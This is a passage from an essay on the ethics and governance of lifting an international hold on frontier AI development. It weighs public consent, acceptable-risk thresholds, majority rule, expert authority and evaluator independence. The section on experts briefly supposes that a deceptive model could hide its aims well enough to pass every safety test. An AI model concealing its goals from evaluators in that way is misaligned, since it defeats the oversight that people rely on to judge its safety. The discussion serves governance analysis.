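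| Finke's scheme | The signatories, using conditions that a new organization proposes | Agreement of all, or of a designated group | Preparedness for rogue AI, misuse and social disruption | Through governments | The agreement ends after five years unless the parties extend it |
| Plan A | The United States and China, with other states as observers; AI systems have a large say after 2040 | Bargaining, with no fixed rule | Published research and safety cases | Open access to research, but no vote | More bargaining, under the threat of destroyed computing capacity |

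## The argument that the public must consent to civilization-scale risk

In most of these proposals, the public takes part only through governments. Critics of the AI companies often respond with the moral argument that development should not proceed without the consent of the people who would die if it went wrong. The full argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody may expose other people to a serious risk of death without their consent or a strong justification.
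2. Resuming frontier AI development would expose everyone to a serious risk of death.
3. Nobody can obtain consent from every individual.
4. When individual consent is unavailable, the nearest substitute is collective authorization, a decision by people or institutions entitled to act for everyone at risk.
5. So frontier AI development may resume only with collective authorization.

People in the AI debate usually assert that the public must consent to such risks without giving the full argument. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, reports that prominent researchers regard building superintelligence without the consent of humanity as "an impermissible imposition". The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technologies "without the consent of the people".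 In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) writes, "No one voted for this." Lovely was responding to Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, who had just said that "legitimate democratic processes" should govern AI. The two seem to agree that some collective authorization is necessary but disagree about whether Anthropic's work has it.

The argument has a gap because its first premise allows a risk without consent if the justification is strong enough, so a developer with such a justification could skip the other steps. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, says that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". Many people at AI companies think they have one, for example that a less careful competitor would otherwise build it first.

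A defender of the argument can try to close the gap by adding that nobody should judge their own case. A company that stands to earn billions from resuming is a poor judge of whether its reasons are good enough, even when they are. But this only shows that somebody else should judge, which could be a court or an expert body. The case for asking the public in particular depends on the question of how much risk is acceptable, which is a matter of values that neither judges nor scientists have special authority to settle.

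### When a risk needs consent

Drivers impose a small risk of death on every pedestrian they pass, without their consent. Robert Nozick discussed this problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If people have a right not to be killed, how small must the chance of killing them be before imposing it no longer violates that right? If no chance is small enough, driving a car or flying a plane over a town requires the consent of everyone at risk, which would make ordinary life impossible. But if some risks are small enough to impose without consent, the threshold can't be derived from the right alone. Nozick considered letting people impose risks as long as they compensate anyone they harm.

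David McCarthy argued in a 1997 article, *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, that people have a right against others imposing risks on them, but that good enough reasons can override it. Sven Ove Hansson offered a test for when that happens in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003). He held that a person may be exposed to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic roughly passes this test, because pedestrians face some danger from drivers but also get ambulances, deliveries and the freedom to drive. On this view, society may expose pedestrians to that danger without each one's consent, provided the system benefits each of them.

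The risk from frontier AI differs from the risk of traffic first in size. Road crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or roughly one person in 7,000. A 1 percent chance of killing everyone would expose each person to about 70 years of that risk at once. Some informed people think the danger is far greater than 1 percent. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent.

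It also matters that everyone would die together. Suppose two technologies each give every person a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. With the first, the deaths are independent, so about 8 million people die. With the second, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that all 8 billion die at once. Each person deciding whether to consent faces the same risk in both cases, but the first technology leaves survivors who can ban it and look after the bereaved, while the second might leave nobody. Compensation, which Nozick uses to make risk-taking permissible, would then be impossible. An argument based on individual rights covers only part of what would be lost, so even unanimous consent might not be enough.

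Unequal benefits make Hansson's test harder to pass. A villager in Malawi would bear the full risk of extinction but might not share in the profits. Bostrom acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might gain more than others, and that participants in a successful launch might get a disproportionate share of the money and glory, but he leaves these inequalities out of his models. Resuming could still be fair to the villager if there were a credible plan to share the benefits, but without one it is hard to see how the arrangement works to the villager's advantage.

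### How small a risk would be small enough

Resumption would presumably come after years of safety work, and the risk might by then be much lower. If it were as small as the everyday risks that people impose on each other, the first premise would no longer require consent. So the argument needs at least a rough threshold above which a risk to the whole world requires consent.

The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found almost no serious earlier work on this question. The best-known answer came from Arthur Compton, a leader of the US atomic bomb project. According to a published interview, he had decided to stop the first bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe was above three in a million. At today's population, that chance corresponds to about 25,000 expected deaths.

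The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State raised the question again, because it might conceivably have created a particle that would convert the Earth into a different form of matter. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over the collider's ten-year life was below 2 in 100 million, and called the collider safe. Kent pointed out that this bound allows up to 120 expected deaths. Another group described bounds as weak as 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, the second group withdrew such remarks but still thought that physical theory alone ruled out the disaster. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments based partly on the original paper, and he knew of no attempt by the laboratory to seek approval again.

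Kent calculated that, to be consistent with established policy on radiation hazards, the risk of catastrophe would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, even without counting future generations. That is billions of times stricter than Compton's limit. His main complaint was that the people in charge of an experiment picked which scientists to consult, and that those scientists set the limit by personal standards the public might not share. Kent wanted society to agree on acceptable bounds well before any risky experiment, in a debate that included experts with no stake in the result.

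The risks that researchers attribute to frontier AI are far above all of these limits. Safety tests as coarse as those in Bostrom's models couldn't confirm a risk of three in a million. For the foreseeable future, then, the risk from removing a hold altogether will be serious by any standard people have used before. The argument is weaker against a single training run in a sealed facility.

### Deaths during a hold

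The most important objection is that a hold also exposes people to death without their consent. Bostrom rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette because a person can safely decline to play that game. MIRI's slogan is that if anyone builds it, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, uses the same reversal and argues that a hold would probably last much longer than its supporters intend. On this account, AI progress depends on better chips, which arrive slowly, and on rising investment, which depends on the mood of the markets. A pause would break the momentum, investors would leave, and only the slow improvement in chips would remain. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than a moderate risk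 of extinction.

This reasoning supports a long delay better than a permanent one, since better chips would eventually make development cheap again. Bostrom lists the opposite danger, that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause and cause an explosive advance once it ended. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that AI development would stay stopped for an extremely long time, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable. Grace compares this worry to being on fire and refusing to let anyone put it out in case you can never get warm again.

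Bostrom describes how a hold on AI development could become permanent. Suppose the people who control the launch date are always fairly young and healthy. They gain by waiting a few decades for a safer launch, but by then similar people have replaced them and have the same reason to wait. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but is more concerned about an international body with broad discretion over timing, which several of the proposals would create. This is a reason to involve more people in the decision, because an electorate includes the very old and the very sick.

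One reply to the objection is that killing people is worse than letting them die. The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined a driver who is hurrying to save five people and can reach them only by running over someone trapped on the road. Most people think the driver must stop, even though the five will die. If AI companies would endanger everyone in order to save the sick, a government that stops them seems like someone stopping that driver. But the person on the road gets nothing from the rescue, while almost everybody alive is at risk from AI and due to die of something it might cure. That makes resuming development more like the surgery in Bostrom's analogy, which needs the patient's consent.

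Another reply is that a hold at a high level of capability leaves powerful AI available for medical research. Bostrom accepts that weaker AI could produce treatments for ageing, and that this would make waiting much less deadly. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than ten years of waiting does now. But he doubts that AI just below the level of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials. Trials would presumably slow a superintelligence's cures as well, so the first years of a hold may cause far fewer deaths than the total that occur during them.

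Inferring what people want from what they stand to gain is also risky. Older people may have more to gain from an early launch, yet Häggström, who is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, calls the case for accelerating "abhorrent" in present circumstances in *full speed ahead*, his response to Bostrom's paper. Bostrom himself says that people's stated preferences may differ from their narrow interests, for example because they care about their grandchildren or disagree about the facts.

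The objection shows that the second premise is incomplete. Both resuming and waiting expose people to death, so neither can be assumed as the neutral starting point. This changes the conclusion but doesn't refute it. If both options put everyone's life at stake, the public has a strong claim to choose between them. It also has a claim to decide whether the hold should begin and whether it should continue. A treaty that keeps the hold in place whenever governments fail to agree would need some form of public renewal, or it would impose deaths on people by default.

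The strength of the objection depends on how dangerous AI still is. At the upper estimate of 62 million deaths for each year of delay, a 50 percent chance of killing everyone alive equals about 66 years of delay in expected deaths, and a 0.1 percent chance equals about seven weeks. So the objection is weak at the start of a hold and becomes stronger as safety research succeeds. If a worldwide vote took a year to organize, the delay could cause more expected deaths than the risk people were voting on. Anyone who wants the public to authorize resumption should therefore want the voting rules ready before developers meet the exit criteria.

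### Whether a majority can consent for everyone

Asking 8 billion people for their consent would be hard, but the bigger problem is that some would refuse. If everyone had to consent, a single refusal would keep frontier AI development paused indefinitely. About 2.4 billion people are also under 18, and the youngest cannot consent to anything.

A vote isn't sufficient just because asking everyone is impossible. A medical researcher who can't get a patient's consent normally has to leave that patient out of the study. In 1996, the United States made an exception for research on emergencies such as cardiac arrest, in which patients are often unconscious and need treatment within minutes. The patient's condition must be life-threatening, existing treatments must be unproven or unsatisfactory, and the experimental treatment must offer that patient a prospect of direct benefit. Researchers also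 have to consult representatives of the community and tell the public what they plan to do. This consultation doesn't count as the patient's consent, and it is required in addition to showing that the risk is worthwhile for the patient. By analogy, a vote to resume AI development should not be the only protection for the people who vote no.

John Locke argued that a majority may bind everyone else because people who join a political society thereby agree to accept majority decisions. David Hume objected that most people never chose to join and cannot easily leave. He compared them to a man carried onto a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule merely by staying aboard when the alternative is to jump into the sea. Jeff Kaufman uses a similar image in *Why I'm Scared About AI* (jefftk, 2026), writing that AI companies have "strapped us into their under-construction airplane".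 Dissatisfied citizens can sometimes move to another country, but moving would not let them escape a global catastrophe.

A better defence of majority rule does not rely on consent. Thomas Christiano, whose view Rost summarizes, holds that institutions must treat people as equals in ways they can recognize. A person who loses a fair vote has not agreed to the result but can see that nobody else's vote counted for more. This is why democracies can send people who voted against a war to fight in it. It is also why "authorization" describes what a vote provides better than "consent" does.

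Even so, the losers of a vote to resume would lack the chance to win next time that makes losing tolerable in most votes. Some acts are also wrong even if a majority votes for them, such as killing innocent people chosen by lottery for the benefit of the rest. Resuming AI development is not as bad as that, because the majority would take the same risk it imposed on others. But people over 80 could gain a great deal from a gamble in which children have a whole lifetime to lose, and the children would have no vote.

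Requiring a two-thirds majority to resume would better protect the minority. People worried about deaths from delay could fairly object that this rule is biased towards waiting. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that simple majority rule is the only way of choosing between two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and always lets one changed vote break a tie. The best reason to accept some bias is that a vote to resume may be irreversible. How much bias this justifies depends on how many people would die during the extra delay.

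A government might try to avoid a vote altogether by arguing that everyone would consent if they thought about it properly. Philosophers call this hypothetical consent. John Rawls gave it a respectable role in political theory by holding that power is legitimate when people exercise it under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens can endorse. Bostrom's models could supply the premise. If launching superintelligence would raise everybody's life expectancy, then surely rational people would agree to it. (Bostrom does not argue this, and says the analysis doesn't support any particular policy on its own.)

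Ronald Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Doctors rely on what an unconscious patient would have wanted only because they can't ask. Guesses about other people's wishes are also unreliable. Bostrom cites a 1998 study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who would have made decisions for these patients systematically underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time. Officials are unlikely to judge the wishes of 8 billion strangers better than relatives judge those of somebody they know well.

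David Estlund has proposed a more demanding version, in which a refusal does not count if it would be morally wrong to refuse. A person who declines to help at a serious accident can't escape the duty by saying "I don't consent". Estlund's version would justify resuming development over people's objections if refusing were clearly wrong, say because the risk had become tiny and millions were dying for lack of treatment. But nobody can show that refusing is wrong while reasonable people still disagree about the size of the risk and how much of it is acceptable, so hypothetical consent is least useful in the disputed cases, which governments would most like to settle with it.

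### Whose authorization counts

A democracy cannot choose its first voters by a vote, because that vote would already need a list of voters. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) treats it as a problem that any theory of democracy has to solve first. A popular answer is the all-affected principle, under which everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

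The principle is hard to apply because who is affected depends on how the vote turns out. A farmer in Peru faces a new risk only if Americans vote to end a hold, so officials would have to know the result before deciding whether she could vote. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible result could affect, which would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, a critique, accepts that this expansive reading is the only coherent one and concludes that the principle can't serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries.

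That is a serious problem for most decisions, since nobody wants the whole world to vote on a town's bus routes. It hardly matters for extinction risk, because a resumption that might kill everyone affects everyone on any reading of the principle. The right boundary is therefore the whole world.

A rival answer, the all-subjected principle, gives a vote to everyone whom a law binds. A worldwide ban on large training runs binds people in every country, so the principle gives all of them a say in imposing it. It gives them no similar claim to a say in ending the ban, because that puts no one under a new legal restriction, even though lifting it may kill them. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, argue on general grounds that the all-subjected principle has serious difficulties and needs the all-affected principle to supplement it, and lifting an AI ban is a good example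 of why.

Theorists also disagree about whether everyone affected should have an equal say. In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Torbjörn Tännsjö compares giving people an equal chance to take part with giving them influence in proportion to their stakes. He thinks proportional influence fits better if democracy is meant to add up interests. With AI, though, a 20-year-old could claim extra votes for having more years to lose, and an 85-year-old could claim them for having the most to gain from faster development. Equal votes seem right, if only because any other weighting would settle the disputed question in advance.

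If the world is the right electorate, no national vote can authorize resumption. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population, so even a unanimous American referendum would leave the other 96 percent exposed to a risk they had not been asked about. The same objection applies to a decision by a company's board. A referendum would still be better than a board decision, because many more of the people at risk would have a say and they could punish the politicians responsible.

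Any workable hold also needs the agreement of governments that are not democratic. The Chinese government can sign a treaty and credibly promise that Chinese companies will obey it, but Chinese citizens did not elect that government and can't remove it. Its agreement is valuable because it shows that the state will comply, but it is little evidence of whether 1.4 billion people accept the risk. Excluding China from the decision would be worse, because its citizens would then be denied a say by other countries as well as by their own government. If China had to become a democracy before its agreement counted, the hold would be impossible to end by agreement.

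In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that represents humanity and is independent of national governments. If governments have to remain in charge, their consent is a second-best substitute for the public's. It would carry more weight if each government had to publish the safety evidence at home and allow open argument about it before signing, though the Chinese government would probably resist even that.

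Future people cannot vote. Some philosophers doubt that extinction would wrong them, because people who never come to exist lose nothing. Kent thinks that counting future lives supports a risk limit many orders of magnitude below the one derived from radiation policy. Wales has had a commissioner to speak for future generations since 2016, and a treaty could create a similar office. Such a commissioner could argue for future people's interests and perhaps delay a decision, but could not consent for them. It is also not obvious what the commissioner should ask for, since future people would have an interest both in existing and in inheriting cures for disease. The claims of today's children are clearer, because most could live with the results of the decision for 70 years or more, and parents or guardians could plausibly cast votes for them.

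### A hold run by two countries

The problem of whose consent counts is most serious if the United States and China jointly run the hold, as they would under Plan A and, at first, under MIRI's US–China agreement. The two countries have a little over a fifth of the world's people. Everyone else would live under a limit and later face a risk without having accepted either.

Companies in the two leading countries would stop at the limit with the best models, the most chips and the most experience, while countries further behind might not be allowed to catch up. One signatory of the Statement on Superintelligence fears that the two powers would eventually build superintelligence together and use force to stop anyone else from doing so. In that case, everybody would have shared the risk, but most of the gains would go to two countries with a monopoly on further invention. This assumes that the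 two countries could control the superintelligence, which is far from certain. The prospect would still give India or Brazil a reason to oppose a hold that might otherwise protect them.

The 1968 nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly divided states into five that could keep nuclear weapons and the rest, which could not. The others were promised disarmament negotiations and help with civilian nuclear power. But each could choose whether to join, and India, Pakistan and Israel never did. A hold on AI cannot allow states to opt out if a single uncontrolled project could endanger the world.

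Two governments could defend starting a hold without asking everyone else. They would be reducing a danger they had largely created, and a country held below the ceiling might later recover the progress it loses. Some of its citizens would die for lack of better medicine, so the two governments would owe it a share of whatever AI the hold allows. Ending the hold without asking is harder to defend, because it would impose a risk of death on more than 6 billion people outside their borders. The first premise of the consent argument therefore applies much more directly to ending the hold than to the hold itself.

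A treaty could reflect the difference by letting the two powers start a hold alone but requiring much wider agreement to end it. Each power would have an obvious reason to refuse, since these terms would let dozens of other governments keep its most valuable industry frozen.

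## The argument that experts should decide

Most of the people with a claim to authorize resumption could not follow a safety case for a frontier model. This is the starting point for the rival view, that the decision belongs to people with technical training. Its strongest version goes like this:

1. Whether it is safe to resume frontier AI development depends on facts that few people understand.
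2. A mistaken decision to resume could be final.
3. People who understand the facts make fewer mistakes about them.
4. When a mistake could be final, the people likely to make the fewest mistakes should decide.
5. So the people who understand the facts should decide when to resume.

Although hardly anyone denies that the facts are difficult or that a mistake could be irreversible, people disagree about whether experts would make fewer mistakes and whether that would entitle them to decide for everyone else.

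### Why ignorance might disqualify voters

Epistocracy is rule by those who know more, or voting power weighted by knowledge. Its best-known living advocate is the philosopher Jason Brennan, whose *Against Democracy* (2016) compares voters to jurors. If a jury convicts a defendant without listening to the evidence, the defendant has a legitimate complaint even if the trial followed every other rule. Brennan concludes that people have a right not to lose their life, liberty or property through incompetent decisions. He thinks elections routinely violate this right, because most voters know little about politics and have little reason to learn, since a single vote almost never changes the result. His suggested remedies include extra votes for people who pass a test and a council of well-informed citizens that could veto laws but not make them.

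A vote to resume AI development resembles a trial more than most elections do, because it depends so much on weighing evidence about a single question. But the right Brennan defends also protects people from incompetent experts. If nobody can yet tell whether a very capable system is aligned, then under his principle nobody, however well trained, may decide to resume.

Democracies already let unelected specialists make some important decisions. The standard defence of independent central banks is that politicians facing an election are tempted to cut interest rates for a quick boom and leave the inflation to their successors. Businesses and workers expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the boom. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott worked out the logic in 1977. Twenty years later Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the US Federal Reserve,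 asked whether other policies, such as taxation, might also benefit from more distance from politics. A government deciding whether to resume AI development would face a similar temptation, since the economic gains might arrive before the next election and any catastrophe after it. Officials with long, fixed terms would be harder to pressure into resuming too soon.

The central bank model supports giving experts only part of the decision. In Britain, the government sets the inflation target and the Bank of England chooses the interest rate it thinks will meet it. For AI, a legislature would similarly set the acceptable-risk threshold and an expert body would judge whether the risk is below it. The public can also see when a central bank misses its target. British inflation reached 11.1 percent in October 2022 against a target of 2 percent, and Parliament could question the Bank's governor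 about it or change the law.

Rost explains that delegation to such institutions works because legislatures can monitor them, assess their performance and take the power back. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and people can judge this from its record. An expert body on AI could build a record of approving small, closely watched increases in capability, but not of removing the hold altogether, which it would do only once. Delegating the small steps is therefore much easier to defend than delegating the decision to remove the hold.

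In the AI debate, people who want experts to decide usually argue for technical standards. Colbourn (2023), in *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, called for a global stop until there was a consensus on safety. In the discussion that followed, Colbourn suggested that a global democratic mandate could also end the stop. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, did not trust the median voter in the world to judge whether training larger models was safe, and wanted governments to enforce "rigorous technical standards". Under Hubinger's preferred scheme, a developer whose model showed dangerous capabilities would have to stop until it could demonstrate that it understood the model well enough to continue.

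Colbourn answered that "consensus" had meant expert opinion all along, and that the public would probably accept less risk than the experts. If so, uninformed voters would mostly err by waiting too long. Waiting too long causes deaths, but a later vote can end the wait. The danger of an irreversible mistake is therefore a stronger argument against letting voters authorize resumption on their own than against giving them a veto.

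Experts are also better placed to stop development than to declare it safe. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would let a network of government AI safety institutes pause development when the risks are unacceptable. It also acknowledges that nobody knows how to make tests of AI systems comprehensive, and quotes the British institute's warning that such tests cannot serve as a safety certificate. One alarming result can justify a pause, but even a long series of reassuring results may only mean that the testers did not think of the right test.

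### Why knowing more does not make someone the boss

David Estlund, who coined the word "epistocracy", grants that some people know better than others and might govern better. But he denies that this entitles them to rule, asking, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor at a dinner party may know that another guest should eat less salt, but that doesn't give the doctor the right to take the guest's plate away. Estlund calls the mistake of inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

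Estlund argues that anyone with power over others must be able to justify that power in terms that all reasonable people could accept, but reasonable people disagree about who is wise. They can also suspect a highly educated group of sharing biases that nobody has identified yet. Frontier AI researchers are mostly young, highly paid and interested enough in AI to have made it their career. An elderly farmer could reasonably doubt that they weigh risks and benefits as she would, even if she couldn't find an error in their work.

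Brennan has a good answer, which is that incompetence takes away the right to rule, even if knowledge doesn't confer it. An ignorant voter helps to impose a decision on everybody, whereas the ignorant guest at the dinner party endangers only himself. This somewhat weakens the case for a simple referendum, but it doesn't show that experts should rule. Society could meet Brennan's demand for competence in other ways, for example by making sure that voters hear the evidence first.

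Robert Dahl considered a similar problem in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). He thought Americans had in effect handed nuclear strategy to guardians without quite deciding to. "Guardians" is Plato's term for rulers who govern because of their superior knowledge and virtue. They would have to know what is good for the public, want to bring it about, and know how to do so. Technical training provides at most some of the know-how. Whether a country may threaten to burn cities full of civilians to prevent a war is a moral question, on which physicists and generals have no special authority.

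Even the technical knowledge was more limited than it seemed, because nobody had experience of a war between two nuclear powers. Alain Enthoven, a young economist at the Pentagon, is supposed to have told a general who pulled rank on him that he had fought just as many nuclear wars as the general had. Someone assessing the first superintelligent system would likewise have no experience of such systems.

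Dahl set a very high standard for guardians, and ordinary voters would not have met it either. He knew this, and spent part of the book looking for ways to inform citizens better. He was willing to leave subordinate decisions to specialists as long as the public kept final control, much as patients rely on doctors but can dismiss them. Those terms rule out delegating a decision to lift a hold permanently if the public could not regain control afterward.

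Thomas Christiano argues from equality that giving the better informed more votes would be unfair as well as risky. People's views of the common good lean towards their own interests and experience, usually without their noticing. If one group has most of the power, it will tend to misunderstand what everyone else needs, even if it means well. Christiano would have citizens choose society's aims, such as how much risk to accept, and specialists work out how to achieve them.

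Expert estimates include value judgments, so this distinction is not sharp, but it still holds. The harder problem for Christiano is that equality seems a poor reason to accept a purely technical mistake that kills everyone. His argument supports public control over the threshold much better than it supports letting the public estimate probabilities.

### When many heads are better than a few

The epistemic case for democracy, unlike the replies above, challenges the claim that experts would make fewer mistakes. Its defenders argue that a large group can be more reliable than its best members. The oldest mathematical support for this is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose voters face a yes-or-no question with a correct answer, each has the same chance of getting it right, and their errors are independent. If that chance is above one half, the majority is more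 reliable than any single voter, and its reliability increases as the group grows.

With three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right if all three are (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), for a total of about 65 percent. With 101 such voters, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. A panel of 11 experts who are each right 80 percent of the time does only slightly better, at about 99 percent. With 10,001 voters who are each right only 51 percent of the time, the majority is still right about 98 percent of the time.

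Condorcet's theorem also works in reverse. If 101 voters are each right only 40 percent of the time, the majority is right about 2 percent of the time, and adding voters lowers that figure further. Nothing guarantees that lay voters would do better than chance at judging whether a model is aligned. A deceptive model could mislead most of them in the same direction. Voters also get much of their information from the same news outlets and online arguments, so their errors would not be independent. The question "should development resume?" also has no correct answer of the kind the theorem requires until somebody has set the acceptable risk.

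Experts are more likely to beat chance, but their judgments are also far from independent. Many of them learned the same methods from the same people, worked for the same few companies and rely on the same tests. People worried about deceptive AI fear that a model could hide its aims well enough to pass every test in use. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of this, and that every expert would then call the model safe. A majority vote could be right at most 80 percent of the time, whether the panel had 11 members or 11,000.

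Hélène Landemore makes a different case for large groups in *Democratic Reason* (2013), drawing on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page. She argues that people who think in different ways can outperform a few very able people who think alike. This is possible because, as Page showed, the squared error of a group's average estimate equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. If the true risk is 10 percent and three people guess 2, 10 and 24 percent, their average squared error is about 87, but their average guess is 12 percent, which has a squared error of only 4. If three experts all guess 5 percent, their average squared error is lower, at 25, but the squared error of their average guess is also 25.

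Variety helps here because the errors partly cancel. If the amateurs had guessed 30, 40 and 50 percent, their disagreement would not have been enough to make up for their errors. Hong and Page's other result, in which randomly chosen problem-solvers beat a team of the best ones, assumes that members recognize a better solution when someone finds it. That assumption is often reasonable in engineering. In alignment research, however, people disagree about whether a proposed solution works at all, and a larger group may be no better at judging whether it does.

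On technical questions, Landemore's argument supports a mixed panel more than a mass vote. The panel would include alignment researchers, security engineers, statisticians, psychologists and some people who think worries about AI are overblown. The case for including ordinary citizens is stronger on practical questions, such as whether a hospital or a power company could cope with an AI failure, because many of them work in such places.

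### How far AI researchers disagree

Giving the decision to "the experts" assumes that they agree on the answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known survey on the question, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. One item asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

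The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. If a legislature set the acceptable-risk threshold at 10 percent, an expert body that reported the median would allow development to resume, while one that reported the mean would not.

The survey's organizers invited roughly 20,000 researchers. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because he thought many questions took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts. The organizers reply in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that they asked about existential risk in four differently worded questions, and that the median answer was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. This is a fair defence of the wording, but it does less to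 show that the one in seven who took part hold the same views as the other invitees.

A team at University College London later surveyed more than 4,000 researchers, and Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that they do not seem to be. The two surveys need not conflict, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent when asked for a number and still worry more about other things. Opinion may also have changed since. Sandle (2026) writes in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development.

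Individual estimates cover almost the whole range, even among well-known computer scientists. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yann LeCun at below 0.01 percent, Yoshua Bengio at 20 percent and Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9 percent. Some of the difference comes from people answering different questions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent for extinction within a decade, and a reported 70 percent within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, which assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown. But differences in wording could not plausibly explain the whole gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

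A government that chose its panel carefully could therefore get almost any answer it wanted. It might ask AI systems instead. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports answers to the 2023 survey question from 241 models made by 33 developers. Developers train their models on much of the same text, so the models' errors may be correlated. If the correlation between any two models' errors were 0.5 (an invented figure), averaging all 241 answers would be about as precise as averaging two independent ones.

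Several proposals would lift a hold only once experts reach a consensus. Scher and colleagues claim there is already a broad consensus that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat that should be addressed. But someone who puts the risk at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 90 percent can both agree with that. Resuming would require agreement on a much stronger claim, that the probability of a specified catastrophe over a specified period is below a specified threshold.

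Counting how many experts agree is a poor way to establish a consensus. If nine members of a ten-person panel put the risk at 0.5 percent and one puts it at 50 percent, officials could announce that 90 percent of experts consider it safe to resume, although the panel's average estimate is about 5.5 percent. The lone dissenter might be a crank, or might be the only member to have noticed a flaw in the tests. It would be more informative if the sceptics said in advance which results would change their minds, and the developers then produced those results. A consensus should also last for some time and include people who have nothing to gain from it, since companies can create the appearance of agreement by hiring optimists.

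### Who pays the experts

Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them. The political scientist Dave Karpf attacked company-led pacing on these grounds in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (September 2026). He accepts that Amodei's concern is sincere but notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

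Amodei had pledged to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, citing the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that power, pay becomes a problem. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic staff beside them will eventually apply for jobs there. If they earn the same and the money comes from the industry's own funders, they are hardly independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to the relationship between Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

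This objection is strong against evaluators whom the companies invite in, but much weaker against expert authority in general. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that an outside checker can be independent even while working in the company's building, provided the company neither pays nor commands that person. They also want a supervisor with the authority to stop a system, and they would count this authority as real only after somebody had used it or tested it under independent observation. In their account, bank supervision began as an agreement among the banks, and statute made it binding only later. AI companies could likewise start by publishing who can stop what, then accept binding contracts and later laws.

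A government could pay evaluators from a levy on all developers, so that no single company controlled their salaries, but that alone would not be enough. The US Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the savings banks it supervised, and lenders could choose their federal regulator by changing their type of charter. The mortgage lender Countrywide switched to the agency in 2007 and was close to collapse within a year. Congress voted to abolish the agency in 2010. A resumption authority would need a monopoly on approval, competitive pay and a ban on moving to a developer for some years after leaving. The ban would make it harder to hire good people, which matters when only a few thousand people in the world have the skills.

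Conflicts of interest can also favour an unnecessarily long hold. Finke warns that someone might spend resources to keep an agreement in place even after safe development became possible. The staff of a body that exists to run the hold could lose their jobs when it ends, and they would take the blame for a disaster but not for cures that arrive late. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention surgeons who keep their death rates low by refusing to operate on very sick patients. To avoid this kind of behaviour, the researchers would judge decisions by the evidence and warnings available at the time, not by how they turned out.

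### The pause on gain-of-function research

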